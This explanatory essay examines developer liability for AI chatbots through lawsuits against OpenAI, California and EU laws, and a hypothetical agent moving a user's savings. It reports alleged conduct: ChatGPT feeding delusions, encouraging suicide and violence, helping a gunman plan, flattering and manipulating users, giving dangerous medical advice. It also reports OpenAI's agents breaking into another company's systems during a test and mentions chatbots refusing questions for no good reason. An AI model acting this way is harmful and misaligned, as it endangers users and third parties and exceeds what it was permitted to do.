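Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in California state court, and its case is one of the coordinated twelve. Soelberg's own estate, run by Emily Lyons, sued in federal court. Lyons alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

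OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the state case was so similar. Federal courts can defer to a state court in this way, but only in exceptional circumstances, and Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. In his five-page ruling, he decided only that the two cases could run at the same time. He did not decide whether the claims were good or whether ChatGPT had caused either death, though the headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* could easily suggest that he supported the claims.

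Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg reasoned that the claims about suicide and killing could have different outcomes. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused a suicide is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused a killing. Whether OpenAI should have warned people also depends on which risk it knew about, or should have known about.

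So a court could hold OpenAI liable for one of these deaths and not the other. Much depends on how broadly the court defines the harm OpenAI should have foreseen. If it defines the risk as deluded users doing something terrible, both deaths are covered. If it treats violence to others as a separate risk, it might find that OpenAI had good reason to expect suicides but much less reason to expect a man to kill his mother.

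The two estates also differ morally. Adams, like Ana's sister, made no decision. Her son killed her, and his estate is asking a court to treat him as a victim too. That is defensible if he was as ill as the complaint describes.

### The shooting at Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, reviewed the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT and opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI bore responsibility. He claimed that a person in ChatGPT's place would be charged as a principal, which in Florida includes anyone who helps or advises someone to commit a crime as well as the person who commits it.

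An investigation does not mean that anyone has been charged, and comparing ChatGPT to a person leaves out what that person understood. Someone who answered a stranger's questions without guessing his plan would be like a shopkeeper who unknowingly sells a murderer a knife. We imagine the person in ChatGPT's place as guilty because we assume he knew why the stranger was asking. Whether ChatGPT understood anything is disputed. If prosecutors want to charge the company, they will need evidence about people or the organisation, which the comparison doesn't provide.

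The widow of one of the victims of the Florida State University shooting has sued OpenAI in a federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack and helped the gunman plan it. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

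Even if OpenAI couldn't have known what this gunman would do, that may not settle the case. The duty in *Garcia* came from a general risk, and another Florida judge could follow that reasoning. But Sewell harmed himself, and he was one of the young users whom the app allegedly targeted. This gunman deliberately attacked other people, so OpenAI can also argue that his crime was an intervening act. The widow's position is stronger if the conversations contained warnings that a reasonable company would have designed its software to catch. Those warnings would have to distinguish the gunman from the many people who ask about violence out of curiosity or for a novel.

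Uthmeier is also suing OpenAI in a civil case, which doesn't require proving that the company took part in a crime. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that he has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails.

### The states' suits and the medical cases

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states filed separate complaints but used the same lawyers and much of the same text. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms range from encouraging suicide and violence to giving poor tax advice. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and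 imitation of feelings as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them coming back, and they accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

When a state sues a company for misleading the public through the company's own claims, it usually doesn't have to prove that those claims led a particular person to make a particular decision, so the hardest question in the Raines' case may never come up. The free-speech defence is also weaker in such a suit, because the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising. The disadvantage is that the state could win without establishing who is responsible for a death.

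In the same week, Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the families, announced new private lawsuits alleging negligence, including one over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

Other plaintiffs are suing over medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, which they call practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

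These cases resemble *Moffatt* more than *Raine*. The patients allegedly wanted to stay well and relied on bad information, so OpenAI can't easily argue that they chose the harm. A doctor can also testify about whether the advice was wrong. OpenAI can still argue that the patients should have asked a doctor first. That is more reasonable than expecting a customer to check an airline's chatbot against the airline's website, but the argument is weaker if the chatbot gave the patients reasons not to see a doctor.

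### Where the cases stand

The second column lists allegations, except in *Moffatt*, where the tribunal found that the chatbot had misled a customer.

| Case | Alleged conduct of the system | Whom the claimants hold responsible | What courts have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Gave false information about refunds | Air Canada | The airline was negligent and had to pay |
| *Garcia* | Made a boy dependent on it and urged him to "come home" | Character Technologies, its founders and Google | Most claims could proceed, and the parties then settled |
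| *Raine* and the coordinated cases | Encouraged suicidal or delusional thinking | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | The February 2026 order grouped twelve cases and did not address fault |
| *Lyons* | Fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | OpenAI and Altman | The April 2026 ruling let the case run alongside the state one and did not address cause |
| Florida State University, widow's suit | Encouraged a gunman and helped him plan | OpenAI | The parties were still arguing about dismissal in October 2026 |
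| Eight states' suits | Encouraged self-harm and violence, gave dangerous advice and manipulated users | OpenAI | The states filed in October 2026 |
| Medical advice suits | Gave dangerous advice about medicines and symptoms | OpenAI | The reports cover only the filing of the claims |

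## What developers owe as systems move from talking to acting

Courts usually consider what a company should have done only after someone has been harmed, but a developer has to decide in advance. No single rule is enough, because each new feature changes what the developer can foresee and control, and how much people rely on the system. Voinea and colleagues argue that a company must take reasonable steps against the risks it can manage, but need not prevent every bad outcome. Those steps are fairly modest for a chatbot that answers questions and much more demanding for one that can move money out of a user's bank account.

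### Giving advice

A developer can test how often its model answers questions about partnership law correctly, even though it doesn't choose each answer. The person asking usually can't, because she doesn't know the law and wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones. So the developer should measure accuracy on the subjects people ask about and tell users where the model is weak.

A line at the bottom of the screen warning that the chatbot can make mistakes does little good, because the same warning appears under an answer about the capital of France and an answer about a partner's liability for the firm's debts. Users would learn more from a warning that appeared only with the kinds of questions the chatbot had answered badly in the company's tests, and that told them who could check the answer.

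A company that fears lawsuits over wrong answers can avoid them by not answering. A person the chatbot misled may have a legal claim, but a person it turned away almost certainly doesn't, even if they couldn't afford an accountant. So liability pushes developers towards refusing. This is a good reason not to demand perfect accuracy, but it isn't a reason against stating the chatbot's limits, which users can read in a few seconds. A careful developer would count both the people its chatbot misled and those it turned away for no good reason.

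### Arguing and encouraging

When a chatbot argues or encourages, it influences the user's judgment, which makes that judgment a less reliable check on the chatbot. The experiments on flattery suggest that users often fail to notice this influence. The developer is better placed to detect and correct it, since it can compare thousands of conversations and retrain the model. It should make sure its system doesn't manipulate people, and test for sycophancy before release. For instance, it could give the model the same restaurant accounts twice, once from an excited user and once from a worried one. If the model's verdict changes with the user's mood, it isn't ready to advise people about their savings.

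The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI systems since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's guide, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The ban is in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces its wording. It has four parts:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
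2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This leads them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act.

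This ban is narrower than the moral duty. Its second part suits chatbots because it covers effects that nobody intended. But the word "purposefully" in the first part makes the ban harder to apply to flattery that emerged from training without anyone choosing it. The third part raises the familiar problem of showing what Ana would have done otherwise.

The ban also does not cover harmless manipulation. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists systems that the European Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm. They include companion apps designed to increase engagement, provided they avoid manipulation and deception, and systems that use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. A smoker might benefit from such a system and still object to being influenced without consent.

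A strict duty not to manipulate could make chatbots too hesitant to urge people to act. A man who keeps putting off a doctor's appointment may need a push, and no formula separates a helpful push from undue pressure. But developers can at least rule out methods that would work just as well for bad advice as for good, such as inventing deadlines or praising the user's courage instead of giving a reason.

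### Remembering people

When a chatbot has a memory, its developer can see changes that don't show in any single conversation. Someone may write for twenty minutes a day in March and for five hours a night in June, and mention her friends less and less. By then she also relies on the chatbot more, because it has a record of her history, which she would have to explain to anyone else from the beginning. So the developer should look for signs of decline, suggest breaks, and help the user turn to other people. Voinea and colleagues also propose showing users how long and how often they talk to the chatbot, as phones do with screen time, and limiting the chatbot's memory and first-person language where these encourage attachment.

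California has begun to require some of this. Its *Senate Bill No. 243*, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, applies to "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It excludes bots that only do customer service and smart speakers that don't form relationships. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, but adults get no such reminder. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

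A newer law, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, goes much further for children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives its full text. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. A company that lets under-18s use a companion chatbot must by default switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some leeway for users aged sixteen and over. It must also limit under-18s to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively, discouraging them from taking breaks or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

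The new law also deletes the older rules for users known to be minors. California laws normally take effect in January, so the reminder every three hours seems to lapse for six months before anything replaces it.

Few people object to such limits for a twelve-year-old, but for adults the charge of paternalism is serious. A developer needs a view about how people should live to call a change in someone's life a decline, and a widow who talks to a companion app every evening may be happier than she was watching television. This objection counts against rationing adults' time. It is weaker against showing them how much time they spend, or training the chatbot not to compete with their friends, because neither takes a decision away from them.

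### Users in danger

Some users are at particular risk because they are young or in despair. Once the developer can recognise them, it can't treat harm to them as unforeseeable. It should estimate its users' ages, respond properly when a user is in crisis, and occasionally protect other people too.

The 2025 law protected minors only if the company knew their age, and the law firm ZwillGen questioned what would count as knowing. A company could avoid the extra duties by not asking. Adam's Law closes this loophole by requiring companies either to use the age information that a phone's operating system or app store supplies or to give every user a child's protections. The second option suits a company that would rather not collect age information, but it would subject adults to a child's limits.

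Both laws require a company to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to refer users to a crisis service. If the company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will harm himself, Adam's Law requires it to tell a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this would put the child in serious danger, or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents, but the law lets them choose the crisis line instead.

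A direct connection is better than a phone number at the end of a message. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, which shows that a referral may achieve little if the conversation then continues as before.

According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, business groups found it too prescriptive, and one group thought it would burden startups disproportionately. Companies with revenue under $500 million do not have to pay for the law's independent safety audits until 2032. OpenAI supported the law. The Georgia General Assembly has passed a similar bill, which includes age checks in some circumstances and a procedure for suicidal users.

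Protecting outsiders is harder, as *Tarasoff* showed. The San Francisco case about an alleged stalker suggests where a developer might start. According to Bloomberg Government, the woman's complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged the man's account in August 2025 and shut it down. It alleges that an employee reviewed the account the next day and restored it, though it contained the names of people he was targeting. The complaint also alleges that the company did nothing when she reported him herself.

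If this is right, the software worked and the failure was human. OpenAI would have needed only to train its reviewers better and answer a woman who wrote in with a name, not to watch its users more closely. Adam's Law requires companies to let outsiders report risks to children. There is no obvious reason to limit this to children, since a report from a frightened person is far better evidence than a statistical flag, and the company can receive it without searching anyone's conversations.

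The drawback of all this is surveillance of private conversations. A teenager who expects his parents to hear about a dark remark may stop confiding in the chatbot, or switch to a model that runs on his own computer, where nobody would notice the remark. Developers can reduce this problem by acting only on serious and specific threats, and by telling users in advance what would make them act. Adam's Law requires companies to warn children whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Developers can't remove the problem altogether, because someone still reads the flagged messages.

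### Acting on someone's behalf

When a chatbot only talks, a bad answer does nothing until a person acts on it. A system that can act removes this check and can repeat a mistake very quickly. A careless bank clerk sends one payment to the wrong account, while a faulty update could misdirect payments for thousands of customers within hours. Developers therefore owe users a chance to confirm irreversible steps, a record of what the system did, and a way to stop it and undo its actions.

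Asking a user to confirm actions works only if it is rare. Suppose an assistant does 300 things a month for its user, three of which can't be undone. If it asks about all 300, she will soon click "yes" without reading, even for those three. She may read the requests if it asks only about the three. For a payment, the request should show the amount and the recipient and make clear that she can't get the money back.

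It also matters who words the request. A system that has spent a month arguing for an investment shouldn't write the message that asks for final approval. A fixed form that people at the company wrote in advance and the model can't alter would keep the system's persuasion out of the request.

Without records, nobody can tell whether the user gave an unclear instruction or the system failed to follow a clear one. Adam's Law requires companies to keep conversations that show serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. A comparable rule for agentic systems might cover each instruction, the permission the system relied on and the action it took. These records would also reveal much about a person's private life, so the company should have to justify keeping them longer than a dispute is likely to last.

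The simplest way to let users undo an action is to delay it. If a payment waits until the next morning, the user can still cancel it. Where no delay is possible, the developer can cap the amount. The developer also needs to be able to halt every copy of the system at once, because they all share the same faults.

Asking users to confirm actions is inconvenient, since people use an assistant to avoid approving things. A worse problem is that a company may ask for confirmation mainly to protect itself. If it can answer every complaint with a record of the user's click, she becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she didn't control. A click should count in the company's favour only if she had the time and information to refuse.

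### Less control over each act, more say over what is let loose

The developer of a printed form controls every word on it. The developer of an agentic system may not know which websites it will visit or which steps it will try. Some people conclude that the developer's duties should weaken:

1. People are responsible only for what they control.
2. The more a system acts on its own, the less its developer controls each act.
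3. So the developer is less responsible for what such a system does.

Others conclude that duties should become strict, so that the developer pays for harm even if it was careful:

1. The developer decides whether to release the system, what it can touch and who can use it.
2. It makes these decisions knowing that it can't control each act, and it profits from them.
3. The people who get hurt often had no say and no way to protect themselves.
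4. So the developer should bear the cost.

A farmer who burns stubble has little control over the fire once the wind rises, and it would be unfair to blame him for the direction of each spark. But he chose when to light it and how much water to keep at hand, and those choices matter so much because he has little control later.

So the first argument is right about single acts, but it doesn't excuse the release. The second argument is better, but it only helps settle who should pay. It doesn't show that a developer who took every sensible precaution deserves blame.

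California has rejected the crudest form of the first argument. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the system caused it autonomously. The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It is narrow because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to someone else's fault, and it doesn't make anyone strictly liable. The California State Senate's analysis lists a federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the technology association TechNet and the state's chamber of commerce among its opponents.

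The EU has moved some way towards strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. A victim must still show that the product was defective.

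According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another company trained the model, and it can't use a contract to escape liability to victims. It must pay if a defect causes physical injury, psychological harm or the loss of personal data, but it doesn't have to pay for lost money.

According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they decide whether it is defective. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, adds that faulty updates and missing security updates can make a company liable for as long as it controls the software. So a developer can't use continued learning as an excuse in the way Löhr's imaginary Alexa suggests. Courts can still reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was partly responsible.

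A directive needs national laws to give it effect, and governments had until 9 December to pass them. Januschewsky reported that, as of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament.

European politicians disagree about whether this is enough. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

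The new directive already covers most injuries like the one in van Sparrentak's charger example. She has a stronger case for a liability law that also covers testing, because a law about products on the market may not cover a system that nobody has put on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, identifies harm during testing as one of the questions behind the renewed debate.

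Strict liability also depends on someone being able to pay. In November 2026 four campaign groups asked a California court for an injunction against several AI companies. Their claim, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. It cites a warning by Anthropic to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For harms of that size, a promise to pay afterwards is worth little, and the only duty that helps is not to release the system until it is safe enough. Ana's loss is far smaller, and an insurer could easily cover it.

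Stricter duties on a company don't settle who inside it must act. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI tries to settle this in advance for the most serious risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), each company that signs must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people in those jobs enough money, staff and information. This is a sensible answer to the problem of many hands, because the person who owns a risk can't later claim that everyone was equally responsible for it.

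### Agents and fiduciaries

The law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others. If Ana sent her brother to sign the restaurant papers, he would be her agent and she would be his principal. What he signed would bind her if she had told him to sign it (actual authority) or had led the restaurant's owner to believe that he could sign for her (apparent authority). If he signed without either kind of authority, she could refuse the deal, and the owner could pursue her brother for the losses.

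Treating an agentic system as the user's agent works quite well as long as it does what the user approved. Ana should answer for a payment she authorised, just as she would if her brother had made it. The comparison fails when the system goes further than she allowed, because the system has no money and nobody can sue it. A human agent can also refuse an instruction, and he owes his principal duties of care and loyalty that others can hold him to.

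It is also unclear who the principal is. Ana gives the instructions, but the developer trained the system and can change it overnight. Ayres and Balkin hold the people and companies behind a program responsible. It would be reasonable to hold the user responsible for what she authorised and the company for any departure from it. But this doesn't settle cases in which the system persuaded her to authorise the payment, since agency law offers little guidance on an agent who carries out an instruction he talked his principal into giving.

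Fiduciary duty deals with that problem. A trustee or a lawyer has power over the affairs of someone who can't easily check their work. The law therefore requires loyalty, which means putting the client's interests first, avoiding conflicts of interest and making no secret profit. Jack Balkin has argued since the 2010s that companies which collect people's private information online should owe them a similar duty. A loyal chatbot would not steer Ana towards a restaurant that paid for the recommendation, or use her fear of poverty to keep her subscribed.

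The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected that a company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whose profits may depend on keeping users hooked. Chatbots add another difficulty, because Ana's friend might use the same one to plan how to raise money from her. A lawyer couldn't act for both of them, but a chatbot company routinely serves people on both sides. Loyalty also doesn't guarantee good advice, since even a devoted friend can be wrong.

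The fiduciary model therefore seems too demanding to apply to every conversation, but about right for a system that manages someone's money. A developer that doesn't want to owe users this much loyalty can choose not to offer such a system.

### The rules developers write for themselves

OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 describe how each company's models should behave, and both reject manipulation. The Model Spec forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, for example by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. The constitution rules out influence that exploits people's weaknesses or bypasses their reasoning, and treats it as a warning sign if the model would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone.

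OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidelines for their models differ more on dependence than on actions. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section about respecting users' ties to other people, which discourages anything that might isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Anthropic accepts any reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who wants working code may not want a programming lesson, but a lonely person might wish the chatbot had helped her find company. Anthropic's standard is more respectful of people who know what they want, but it is harder to test than OpenAI's because nobody can look up what a user would endorse on reflection. The two companies' guidelines on actions are similar, and both call for particular care before steps that are hard to reverse.

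These rules are worth having, partly because a company that has forbidden manipulation in writing can't plausibly claim that it never thought of it. But the company writes, interprets and can change the rules, and their effect depends on how well it trains its models to follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released an update that flattered users in April 2025. A developer owes its users the behaviour the rules describe, so measurements of that behaviour matter more than the document.

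### Ana types "all right, let's do it"

In version 4, these words are enough to move Ana's money. They might mean that she approves of the plan, wants to pay a deposit, or wants to send all her savings tonight. The developer owed her a fixed form showing that the payment was all her savings and that she couldn't reverse it, and then a night to change her mind. It also owed her an adviser whose arguments didn't depend on her mood.

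If she had all this and still paid, she is responsible for the transfer. The company may have to answer for how the chatbot argued, but not for the speed of the payment. If the system sent the money on the basis of just five typed words, the company removed the pause in which she might have rung her sister, and it bears a large part of the responsibility even though she meant what she typed.

The new laws would do surprisingly little for her. Which of them applies depends on where she lives.

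| Rule | Applies from | Effect on Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 243 | January 2026 | None, because its duties to adults concern suicide and knowing that the chatbot is a machine |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | None, because she is an adult |
| California, AB 316 | January 2026 | The company can't argue that the system acted autonomously |
| EU, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | A regulator could fine the company if the conversations meet every part of the ban |
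| EU, Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | None, because she lost only money |

If Ana were seventeen, Adam's Law would require safeguards on the memory and reasonable measures against the excessive praise, and she could sue over a financial loss of more than $1,000. It is hard to believe that she would stop needing any of this at eighteen, though an adult should be able to switch the protections off.

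Her bank is unlikely to help. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses themselves. That leaves her with a negligence claim against the developer, whose lawyers will start their defense with the five words she typed.

Ana's sister typed nothing into the system, so a developer that lets it make payments from an account should have it ask whether anyone else has a claim on the money before it sends the whole balance. If the sister sues Ana in California, AB 316 applies to Ana too, because she used the system. Ana can't argue in her defense that it acted on its own, but she can point to the developer's share of the fault.
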